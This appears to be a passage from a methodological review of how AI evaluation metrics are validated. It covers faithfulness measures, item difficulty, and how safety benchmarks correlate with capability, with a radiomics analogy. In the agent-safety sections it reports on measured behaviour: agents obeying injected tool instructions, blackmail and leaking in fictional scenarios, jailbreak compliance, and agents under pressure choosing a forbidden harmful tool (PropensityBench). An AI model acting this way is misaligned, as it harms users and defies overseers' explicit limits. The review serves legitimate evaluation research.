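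The labels have problems of their own. The annotators could probably tell whether an answer was right, which may have influenced their verdicts, so some of the link with accuracy could come from the labelling. The benchmark's documentation had also swapped the meaning of its label codes, and anyone who relied on it would have confused the correct answers with the incorrect ones. (The maintainers have since fixed it.)

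Angdembay and colleagues repeated the test without annotators. They gave a model a hint towards the right answer on problems it had just failed, and kept the cases where it switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal metric was inverted again, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the faithful chains came from problems the model had solved unaided, where deleting a step should have little effect. The result is therefore good evidence for their explanation of the inversion, but weaker evidence about faithfulness in general.

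### Newer measures

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared several measures on two models. They added hints to GPQA questions and kept those where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rate Qwen3 as more faithful.

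Three measures put the two models in the right order. One measures how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the reasoning. The other two use gradients to estimate how strongly the answer would respond to small changes in the prompt or in the reasoning. The measure closest to the 2023 one, which compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning, put the models in the wrong order. Another approach blocks the answer's direct access to the prompt. In a separate test on code repair, its results depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer, so certainty is another proxy to check.

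With only two models, a worthless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The differences were statistically significant across individual answers, but this shows only that the two models differ on each measure, which could happen for many reasons. Jia and colleagues also did not check whether the successful measures track accuracy. Their results give good reason to distrust the measure that failed, but much less reason to trust the other three.

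Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, did compare their measure with correctness. They first have a language model work out which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of a step depends on those earlier steps, and how much it depends on anything else in the chain:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps / total dependence on earlier steps

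Suppose an answer follows from step 4 alone. If step 4 provides 0.9 units of information about the answer, and steps 1 to 3 add another 0.1, the answer's unfaithfulness is 10%. Averaging over a whole chain in the same way gives a global score.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to hidden influence by giving models their own earlier answer, with a note that an expert agreed with it, and telling them not to mention this. On the MATH competition problems, this raised the answer-level score of Qwen3-30B from 3.1% to 5.0%. Supplying an outline of the intermediate steps instead raised the global score from 17.7% to 18.9%. Both increases are small, but each appeared in the score that the added information would be expected to affect.

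Cliff's delta was used to measure the link with correctness. It is the chance that a wrong answer has a higher score than a right one, minus the chance that it has a lower one. For Qwen3-30B, it was −0.12, −0.12 and 0.25 for the answer-level score on three datasets, and 0.19, 0.15 and −0.18 for the global score. The signs varied, and the results for four other models were no more consistent. The measure therefore doesn't simply duplicate correctness, although 0.25 is too large to count as no association.

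The answer-level score correlates with the model's uncertainty about its answer at 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the model and dataset, and uncertainty takes much less computation. Nobody has yet shown what the score adds once uncertainty is known. The global score is largely unrelated to answer uncertainty, so it is the better candidate. However, the step-removal metric also looked reasonable until it was compared with human labels of faithfulness, and neither of these scores has been tested that way.

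Liu and colleagues' test of correctness compared right and wrong answers from the same model on the same dataset, while the earlier test by Bentham and colleagues compared whole models and benchmarks. A metric can pass Liu's test and fail Bentham's. Qwen3-4B, for example, had a global score of 17.3% on MATH, where it solved 76% of the problems, and 22.1% on Omni-MATH-2, where it solved 34%. Difficulty may affect the score, but two benchmarks are too few to establish a trend.

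### Item difficulty

Accuracy depends on both the model and the questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the two. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question (or item) a difficulty b on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If ability is one unit above difficulty the chance is 73%, and if it is two units above, 88%. (This version ignores lucky guesses, which matter in multiple-choice tests. Longer versions add a parameter for them.)

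Differences in difficulty can create a difference between two identical models. Suppose both have an ability of 0 without reasoning and 1 with it. On easy items (b = −2) they are right 88% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. On hard items (b = 1) the figures are 27% and 50%. If the two attempts are independent and there are four options, as before, each model gives the same answer on 84% of the easy items and 26% of the hard ones. Now suppose they answer different mixtures:

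| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 80 | 20 |
| Hard items | 20 | 80 |
| Same answer on easy items | 84% | 84% |
| Same answer on hard items | 26% | 26% |
| Same answer overall | 72% | 37% |

Model A looks almost twice as unfaithful as model B, but the whole difference comes from the mix of easy and hard items. The models are the same within each level of difficulty, and giving both levels equal weight puts each model at 55%.

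Evaluators can unintentionally compare models on different mixtures of questions. They may drop unreadable replies, which are often more common on hard questions. Jia and colleagues kept only the questions on which a hint changed the answer, and those may differ between the two models.

Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how many of the harder questions they solve, so checking that their accuracy matches does not account for task difficulty. *RankLLM* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 100 questions, in which some of the invented models differ in this way.

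### Ways to measure difficulty

The most common way to measure an item's difficulty is to count the models that get it wrong. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026), a benchmark for minority languages in China, gives its multiple-choice items to 14 models and sorts the items into five levels, from "very hard" (at most two models are right) to "very easy" (at least twelve are). If every model answers every item, the one-parameter item response model puts the items in the same order as this count.

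Difficulty levels are circular if they are based on the mistakes of the models being compared. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids this by deriving difficulty from the biological classification of the species. Other measures include the length of a sum and the time people need for a task, which METR uses for its time horizons. All three are independent of the models, but items that are hard for people or classed as hard in a textbook may be easy for a model.

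Expert ratings are another independent source, though an expensive one. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) estimates the difficulty of medical cases automatically and uses physicians only to check the estimates. It averages three signals from four reasoning models: how long they reason, how much their answers disagree and how unconfident they are. The resulting levels matched the physicians' majority rating 88.9% of the time. Despite this strong agreement, the levels would be a poor control for difficulty when testing an uncertainty metric, because they are partly based on the models' uncertainty. Comparing cases within a level would remove some of the signal that the metric is supposed to detect.

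Estimates of difficulty can also be too noisy to control for much of its effect. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, estimated difficulty had a rank correlation of only −0.40 with models' scores.

### What survives matching

Splitting the data by correctness is a sensible control for a faithfulness metric, but it can't work for a confidence metric, which is meant to predict correctness, because correctness doesn't vary within each group. Tests of a confidence metric should control for question difficulty instead. A confidence score that depended only on question difficulty would separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well across a whole benchmark, without measuring anything about the particular answer.

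*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents XConf, a method that keeps a record of a model's past tasks, its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new answer, a component called Recall finds the 50 most similar past cases and calculates how often the model was right. XConf averages this rate with a new confidence estimate that the model gives after reading some of its record. The researchers had good reason to worry that a success rate on similar tasks could easily be just an estimate of difficulty.

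An item's difficulty was measured by how many of the three other models in the study solved it, and the AUROC was then calculated among items of equal difficulty. A metric that detected only difficulty would score close to 0.5.

| Method | AUROC, four reasoning benchmarks, unmatched | AUROC at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| XConf | 0.83 | 0.79 |

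The unmatched figures are plain averages of the published results for four models, and the matched ones may combine the benchmarks differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. Still, most of the signal remained after matching. XConf's lead over stated confidence seems to have shrunk from about 0.07 to 0.05, which suggests that some of the original advantage came from recognising hard questions.

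Using other models' errors avoids the circularity, but three models can sort items into only four levels. If all three have an ability of 1, they will all solve an item of difficulty −1 about 68% of the time and an item of difficulty 0 about 39% of the time. Both items will often fall in the easiest level, so some of the remaining 0.79 could still reflect difficulty. Using more models would make the test stricter.

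Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested their detector of made-up details on cases grouped by how many parameters the agent had to fill in and by how many turns the conversation had. The detector's AUROC stayed between 0.926 and 0.982 in every group, so these two features can't account for its performance. They also state that its advantage over a language-model judge does not shrink on harder cases, but their numbers don't quite support this. The lead fell from 0.062 in the shortest conversations to 0.028 in the longest, perhaps because both detectors were already close to the maximum of 1.

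Angdembay and colleagues controlled for difficulty without assigning levels. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on a model's internal activations to distinguish hint-driven chains from genuine ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen. But the hint-driven chains all came from problems that the model had failed at first, so a probe could succeed by recognising hard problems. Angdembay and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the questions alone. These reached 0.646 and 0.664, so a good part of the first probes' apparent success was possible before the model had written any reasoning.

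They then applied both kinds of probe to the human-labelled chains with wrong answers. For Llama, the probe trained on full chains averaged 0.616 across the model's layers, while the question-only probe averaged 0.413. Part of the first probe's signal therefore probably reflected the reasoning itself. For Qwen, the full-chain probe scored 0.484, no better than chance.

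## Correlations across panels of models

Most of the tests so far compared a metric with one proxy, often on only a few models. Panel studies run many models through many benchmarks and correlate the scores. Each benchmark gives one score per model, so 12 models that answer 10,000 questions each provide only 12 data points for a correlation.

### A capability score from many benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this design to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

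They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and ran a principal component analysis. Each model's value on the first component became its capability score. They then reversed the safety benchmarks' scores where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

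The first component explained 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. Their correlations with the amount of computation used in training were about the same, at 0.80 and 0.62. Many other safety benchmarks also correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

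They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they noted that pairs of capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. A capability test should correlate more strongly than that with a score built from 12 benchmarks, because the combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. A component that captures 70.8% of the variance in 12 benchmarks correlates with a typical one of them at about √0.708 = 0.84. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena's 0.62 is well below it, despite being close to the average for pairs of benchmarks.

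The 0.40 threshold is also imprecise, because with 26 models an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from just above zero to 0.68. The models are now obsolete, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have kept the basic design.

### Traits and methods

A capability score can't show whether two bias benchmarks agree about bias. Psychologists have a tool for this kind of question, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates all the results. Here is an invented matrix for honesty and reasoning, each tested once with multiple-choice questions and once with free answers that a language model judges:

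| | Honesty, multiple choice | Honesty, judge | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, judge | 0.30 | | |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.65 | 0.20 | |
| Reasoning, judge | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If both honesty tests measure honesty, they should correlate strongly despite their different formats (convergent validity), and more strongly with each other than with the reasoning tests (discriminant validity). These tests show neither kind of validity, because the two honesty tests correlate at only 0.30, while the multiple-choice honesty test correlates at 0.65 with the multiple-choice reasoning test. The format seems to affect the scores more than honesty does.

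Real benchmarks don't fill a complete grid like this, because each usually tests one concept in one format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to 56 existing benchmarks, of which 17 covered four capability concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, ran 53 models from 31 families, and compared the resulting model rankings.

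Before interpreting the rankings, they dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They dropped another four because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, probably because HELM put solved examples in its prompts and they did not. On the other ten benchmarks they shared with HELM, the average rank correlation was 0.74. This check is fairly weak, because only three models appeared in both datasets, and two random rankings of three models agree perfectly one time in six.

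### One ability or two

Besides correlating rankings, Desai and colleagues tested pairs of benchmarks question by question. For each pair, they made a table of which models had answered which questions correctly and hid 20% of the entries. They then predicted the hidden entries with the one-parameter item response model in two ways. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. The test statistic is the improvement in AUROC:

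ΔAUC = AUROC with two abilities − AUROC with one ability

If the two benchmarks measure the same thing, the second ability shouldn't help and ΔAUC should be close to zero. If a single ability predicts the hidden answers with an AUROC of 0.80 and two abilities reach 0.86, a model's results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on the other. These are the average gains:

| Pairs of benchmarks | ΔAUC |
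|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept, all concepts | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept, all concepts | 0.032 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and any capability | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning are hard to tell apart from benchmark scores. Adding a second ability to the analysis helps no more for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. The rank correlations show the same pattern, and summarisation is the only capability concept that stands out. A developer who reports separate scores for knowledge and reasoning may therefore be reporting largely the same information in both.

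By contrast, safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks for the same concept. Desai and colleagues think these benchmarks could still be well made, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Doctors, for example, combine five signs into the Apgar score for newborn babies without expecting them to correlate. But if bias is similar, no single benchmark can measure all of it.

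Scores on ethics and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated with capability scores almost as strongly as scores on different capability benchmarks correlated with each other. For unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. A strong negative correlation indicates redundancy as much as a positive one does, because capability predicts the score in both cases.

The gain of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests) could come from a single tendency to refuse, which raises one score and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues take it as a sign that the benchmarks measure separate traits. But the version with one ability assumes that a model which does well on one benchmark also does well on the other, and these two scores are strongly inversely correlated. Desai and colleagues reversed the unsafe-behaviour scores before fitting for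 this reason. Unless they also reversed one of the scores here, the gain doesn't show that there are two traits.

### Shared formats and a mislabelled test

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same design tended to rank models similarly. The rankings from BBQ's gender questions and its race questions were more alike than the rankings from two gender tests in different benchmarks. If "gender bias" were one stable property, the two gender tests should have agreed more closely.

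A partial Mantel test compared the effects of format and concept across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. This test is a regression in which each data point is a pair of benchmarks and the outcome is their correlation. Sharing one of three formats had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had a coefficient of 0.138. With only two formats, with and without a language-model judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

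A shared judge could plausibly do this, because favouring one model's style on two benchmarks raises that model's score on both. But refusal benchmarks usually need free-form answers, and therefore a judge, so answer format and the concept being measured partly overlap. The regression probably depends heavily on exceptions like SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal test whose rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of judged refusal tests.

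BBQ's accuracy score seems to measure reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

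The same test suggests that DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, is closer to knowledge than to its own group. Models predict whether a person of a given age, race, gender and education earns more than $50,000, and score worse if their answers differ between demographic groups. A model that knows more about real income gaps may therefore get a worse score. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, stayed clearly closer to its own group than to any capability concept.

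This test somewhat favours relabelling. Bias benchmarks barely correlate with each other, so any bias test that requires some ability will tend to correlate better with the reasoning benchmarks, which form a more consistent group. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning, but it doesn't show that the score contains no information about bias. BBQ has a separate bias score, which developers could report alongside accuracy.

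### Four agent-safety benchmarks

A developer choosing a model for an agent may look at a single safety score. In their July 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues asked whether it matters which score the developer picks. They ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks:

- R-Judge, whose F1 score rewards a constant answer of "unsafe", asks a model to recognise unsafe records of what an agent did.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
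- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models have results.

Eighteen models have results on AgentHarm, R-Judge and InjecAgent, and their rankings differ widely across the three. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score, at 0.89, but it labels only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as safe, the lowest share of any model, and is second to last on InjecAgent. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to complete the task. The disagreement means that a developer can't replace one benchmark with another, but it doesn't make any of them invalid, since they target different behaviours.

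R-Judge's correlation with capability depended on the metric used to summarise its results. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76 and balanced accuracy at 0.71, but the share of harmless records cleared, computed from the same verdicts, correlated at only 0.16. Of the three, only F1 and balanced accuracy measure how well a model spots danger. A researcher could therefore present R-Judge as redundant or as independent of capability by choosing the metric.

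Wang and colleagues then compared the safety scores with three outcomes measured outside these benchmarks. One was success on τ²-bench's simulated retail customer-service tasks. Another was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The last was how safely it responded to forbidden requests written as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The first row of the table gives plain rank correlations with capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA together. The other rows give partial correlations that control for capability.

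| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records cleared | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

AgentHarm's partial correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak safety is the only statistically significant one in the table. It shows that AgentHarm contains information that two knowledge tests don't. But some agreement is expected, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and both use OpenAI models as graders. AgentHarm's partial correlation with blackmail and leaks is only 0.13, so these results don't support treating it as a measure of general safety.

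The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16. Among the 19 new models alone, it was 0.07. But the interval for the change includes zero, so the data don't establish that newer models behave differently.

### Small panels and related models

The correlation between two of these scores, AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless records cleared in R-Judge, went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

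A simple calculation could have raised doubts at the start. After a transformation that makes its distribution roughly normal, a correlation has an approximate standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With seven models, the 95% interval around −0.64 runs from about −0.94 to 0.22, which includes zero. If the two scores were unrelated, seven models would give a rank correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. A correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time, as it did in Wang and colleagues' random draws of seven models.

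The larger panel, with 18 models, is also inconclusive. The interval around its correlation of 0.02 runs from about −0.45 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

These intervals assume that every model is an independent data point, which is rarely true. Models from one developer often share training data and safety policies. Suppose a panel has 18 models in six groups of three, and the models within each group behave almost identically. If all 18 models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.60 would have an interval from 0.19 to 0.83. With six independent cases, the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.95.

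Related models can also create a correlation that has little to do with capability. If one developer trains three strong models to refuse often and another makes three weak models that rarely refuse, capability and refusal will correlate strongly across the six models because the two companies have different refusal policies. This can happen even if each developer's stronger models refuse no more than its weaker ones.

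Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a larger panel of 41 models from 12 organisations. Within single organisations, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks, and its sign varied. After they adjusted for capability, the organisation that made a model explained about 34% of the variation in safety ranks on blackmail and leaks, and 57% on jailbreaks. Models with similar knowledge scores can therefore differ a lot in safety depending on who made them.

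The usual remedy is to calculate intervals by resampling whole families or organisations instead of single models. For AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, this gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 around the correlation of 0.72, so the relationship is probably real but could be quite weak. Desai and colleagues also resampled families for their rank correlations. For ΔAUC, however, they resampled only the questions, and the intervals are as narrow as 0.0319 to 0.0326. The result therefore depends little on the choice of questions, but these intervals don't measure how much it would change with other models.

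### One component, different rankings

In their cybersecurity audit, which exposed many pipeline failures, Berriche and colleagues also checked the 23 tasks for redundancy. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of ten models. The first component explained 95.25% of the variance and was the only one to pass Horn's parallel analysis. They concluded that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single dimension.

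Yet similar tasks ranked the models quite differently. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to score the severity of software vulnerabilities, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.29. For tasks on naming the group behind an attack, tau was 0.24. Ten models form 45 pairs, so these values mean that about 16 or 17 pairs changed order. Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to incompatible scoring rules. (With ten models, either tau could also be zero in a larger panel.)

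The two findings fit together if the component measures something other than how the models rank. Berriche and colleagues describe a table with tasks as rows and models as columns, and they standardised the columns. A component analysis of that table measures how similar the models' profiles are across tasks. Here is an invented example:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 92 | 90 | 88 |
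| Task 2 | 58 | 60 | 62 |
| Task 3 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The three columns are almost perfectly correlated, because every model does well on task 1 and poorly on task 3. One component explains more than 99% of the variance. But the models rank A, B, C on task 1 and C, B, A on task 2, so the component contains almost no information about which model is better.

The published scores support this reading. After standardisation, no model scored above 8.3% on CTI-Bench's attack-technique task or below 75% on RedSage-Bench's command-line task. Differences in difficulty this large would dominate any analysis with models as columns. If tasks had been the columns, a first component explaining 95.25% of the variance would require an average correlation of about 0.95 between tasks. But the correlation is only about 0.37 between SecEval and CTI-Bench's task on software weaknesses, and about 0.37 between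 MMLU-CS and AthenaBench's task on choosing mitigations. Two separate pairs with correlations this low rule out a first component that large.

The component is therefore poor evidence that the 23 tasks are redundant for comparing models. To test for redundancy, the researchers would have to put the tasks in the columns and treat each model as one observation. Even if one component then dominated, some pairs of models could still switch order between tasks, because the component mainly reflects large gaps between strong and weak models, while tau weights every pair equally.

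### A benchmark designed to exclude ability

A benchmark's makers can try to keep capability out of the task instead of testing for redundancy afterwards. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure whether a model would misuse a dangerous capability if it had one. It gives an agent a task and two tools that are both supposed to complete it. One is safe, and the other is harmful and explicitly forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error that the agent can't fix. Pressure on the agent, such as a deadline or a threat to its budget, grows over up to 12 messages. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool.

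Because the harmful tool is easy to use, a weak model can choose it as readily as a strong one. OpenAI's o3 chose it in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Across 12 models, the correlation between safety and Chatbot Arena rating was about 0.10, and Sehwag and colleagues concluded that this kind of safety is largely independent of general capability.

The design makes that conclusion plausible, but the correlation adds little support. With 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64. That range includes the 0.62 that Ren and colleagues found for Chatbot Arena and considered high. The models also come from only five developers. Google's three models scored between 68% and 79%, while OpenAI's four scored between 10.5% and 46.1%, so the result may depend heavily on which developers are in the panel.

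A low correlation with capability doesn't make a score stable, either. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the same warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. It had looked safer than o3-mini and Qwen 2.5 32B, but looked worse than both with the new names. If a model avoids harmful actions because of their consequences, the tool's name shouldn't matter. A stability test should catch this kind of rank reversal.

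### How the analysis changes the answer

Researchers also use panel correlations to validate new benchmarks, by showing that a new benchmark ranks models much as an established one does. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) point out that this practice has no standard procedure, which can lead to invalid conclusions. They released the BenchBench software package to make such comparisons more consistent. Another version of the work, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, analyzes more than 40 benchmarks and finds that the measured agreement changes significantly with choices of method that researchers often overlook.

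The range of models in a panel can greatly affect the correlation. Ren and colleagues' panel ran from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of its time. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates with capability at 0.79 across such a panel, and a buyer is interested only in leading models, whose capability scores have a quarter of the standard deviation. If the relationship is linear and the remaining variation stays the same, the correlation among those models would be only about 0.3. The benchmark is mostly redundant for telling tiny models from large ones, but it could still help the buyer choose. Similarly, a low correlation among similar models doesn't show that a metric is independent of capability in general.

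A researcher can also choose the metric, as R-Judge shows, and decide whether to count related models separately. It makes sense to fix these choices before calculating anything, and to publish the scores so that others can try different choices.

### When safety improves with capability

The main objection to this approach is that some safety properties improve as models become more capable. A model has to know some chemistry to recognise that a request is really about making a nerve agent, and a more capable model may cause fewer accidents because it makes fewer mistakes. A benchmark for either property should correlate with capability, so discarding it for that reason would mean losing a correct measurement.

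Ren and colleagues accept that safety and capability are intertwined, since greater capability can reduce accidents but also increase the harm from deliberate misuse. Their concern is with what researchers claim, because if a benchmark score rises whenever someone trains a larger model, a higher score is not evidence that safety research has achieved anything beyond the effect of scale. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

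The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether a metric is worth having. As Wang and colleagues argue, a score is valid for a particular use, and its value depends on what it adds to that use once capability is known. This can vary between uses of the same benchmark.

If a safety benchmark ranks models in the same order as MMLU, running it adds almost nothing for a company that wants to rank models and already has their MMLU scores. The property the benchmark measures may still be real and important.

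To show that a new training method makes models safer, a developer should train the same model with and without the method and check whether the safety score rises by more than any change in capability would predict. A benchmark can show such a gain even if it correlates strongly with capability across a panel, but the developer then has to measure capability as well.

For a release decision, a model's score matters more than its rank. Suppose scores on a test of recognising dangerous requests correlate with capability at 0.90 and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predictions from capability would typically miss by √(1 − 0.90²) × 10 = 4.4 points. If the developer requires a score of at least 95% and capability predicts 97%, the model could easily fail. The developer has to run the test, because its purpose is to detect models that are less safe than their capability suggests.

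## How medical imaging screens its measurements

Radiomics is a branch of medical imaging in which software computes hundreds of numerical features from a scan. Researchers hope that some of these features predict how a disease will develop. Where a radiologist might describe a lung tumour as large and uneven, the software starts from an outline of the tumour and calculates features such as its volume, its average brightness and how often neighbouring points share a shade of grey. It often repeats the brightness and texture calculations on filtered copies of the image, which can bring the total to more than a thousand features.

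Researchers then look for a signature, a combination of features that predicts an outcome such as survival or the return of the cancer. They usually have many more features than patients, so false discoveries are a constant risk. *Radiomics as a personalized medicine tool in lung cancer* (Fornacon-Wood, Faivre-Finn and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 43 studies that tried to predict outcomes in the most common form of lung cancer, and found that the signature differed substantially from study to study.

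### The usual screen

A radiomics screen starts with more than one measurement of each patient. Ideally the patient has a second scan a few minutes after the first, but this means extra radiation. Some teams instead scan a phantom, an artificial object with known contents. Others have radiologists redraw the tumour outline, or use software to simulate a second scan by altering the first.

In *Establishment of a CT-based radiomic feature robustness databank for OPC patients*, Wang, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2025) used the software method on scans of 1,274 people with throat cancer. Their program applied 60 random combinations of changes to each image: shifting it by a fraction of a pixel, rotating it by up to 20 degrees, adding noise and deforming the outline. Of 1,395 brightness and texture features, 470 had an average ICC above 0.9. The method is cheap and needs no new scans, but it can't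 simulate a different make of scanner.

The researchers then discard every feature whose ICC is below a cut-off, often between 0.75 and 0.9. Next they group the remaining features by correlation, so a later study can keep one from each group. Careful teams also check each feature against tumour volume, which any hospital can measure without radiomics.

Lecler and colleagues followed this sequence except for the volume check. A senior radiologist outlined each patient's tear glands once, and a junior one did so twice, three weeks apart. A feature passed if it had an ICC of at least 0.8 for every pair of outlines and a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of at least 0.9 between the junior radiologist's two outlines. The CCC is very similar to an absolute-agreement ICC and equals 1 only if both measurements are identical for every patient. They then put features with a Spearman correlation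 above 0.9 into the same cluster and ended up with 51 clusters.

The ICC cut-off of 0.8 is more lenient than it looks, because Lecler and colleagues used the version of the ICC for the average of two readings, which corresponds to only 0.67 for a single reading. This may be why changing the ICC threshold made little difference as long as the CCC threshold stayed at 0.9. Lowering the CCC threshold let in more features, and these formed new clusters instead of joining the old ones. Lecler and colleagues saw this as a sign that a strict screen may discard valuable information, but noisy features would also form new clusters.

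The 51 clusters are not fully independent, since two features that correlate at 0.85 can end up in different clusters. Each patient had only one scan session, and all sessions used the same machine, so the study tested whether features stay consistent when the outline is redrawn but not when the patient is rescanned. It also didn't test whether any of the features predict anything.

### From repeat scans to other scanners

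Jha, Mithun and colleagues (2021), in *Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features*, put 1,080 features through a wider range of tests. They scanned a phantom on three machines, used repeat scans of lung-cancer patients from the public RIDER dataset, and compared scan protocols in their own patients. A feature passed a test if its ICC was at least 0.9.

| What changed between scans | Who or what they scanned | Features that passed |
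|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Phantom | 45% |
| Nothing | Patients | 82% |
| Settings, on the same machine | Phantom | 30% |
| Machine | Phantom | 14% |
| Slice thickness (2 or 5 mm) | Patients | 47% |
| Contrast agent and tube current | Patients | 14% |

The phantom did worse than the patients on repeat scans, probably because its inserts are plain spheres that resemble each other, which lowers the ICC, while real tumours vary a lot. (The abstract of the paper states that slice thickness did more damage than the contrast agent, but the results show the opposite.)

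Jha and colleagues also took the median ICC across experiments. By that measure, 46.1% of the features were repeatable in the phantom and patients together, and 22.5% were reproducible in patients when the scan protocol changed. Only 138 features, or 13%, passed every test. A hospital that only repeated its own scans would therefore have judged many of the features to be sound. Similarly, a benchmark that a laboratory has rerun only in its own harness has passed, at most, the tests in the first two rows of this table.

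Tumour volume had a median ICC of 0.99, higher than that of any feature Jha and colleagues recommended. About 7% of the 1,080 features had a correlation of 0.9 or more with volume.

### Lung tumours and rectal tumours

*Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis* (van Timmeren, Leijenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested whether stability depends on the feature alone, in which case one good study could produce a list of stable features for everyone to use. It compared 542 features in repeat scans of 27 lung-cancer patients from RIDER and 40 rectal-cancer patients.

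Of the 542 features, 446 were more stable in the lung data than in the rectal data. With a CCC cut-off of 0.85, 234 features passed in the lung data and nine in the rectal data. Eight of those nine also passed in the lung data, but selecting features from the lung data alone would have kept 226 that failed in the rectal data.

The ranking of features by stability partly carried over between datasets. The lists of the 100 most stable features in each dataset had 36 features in common, compared with about 18 expected by chance.

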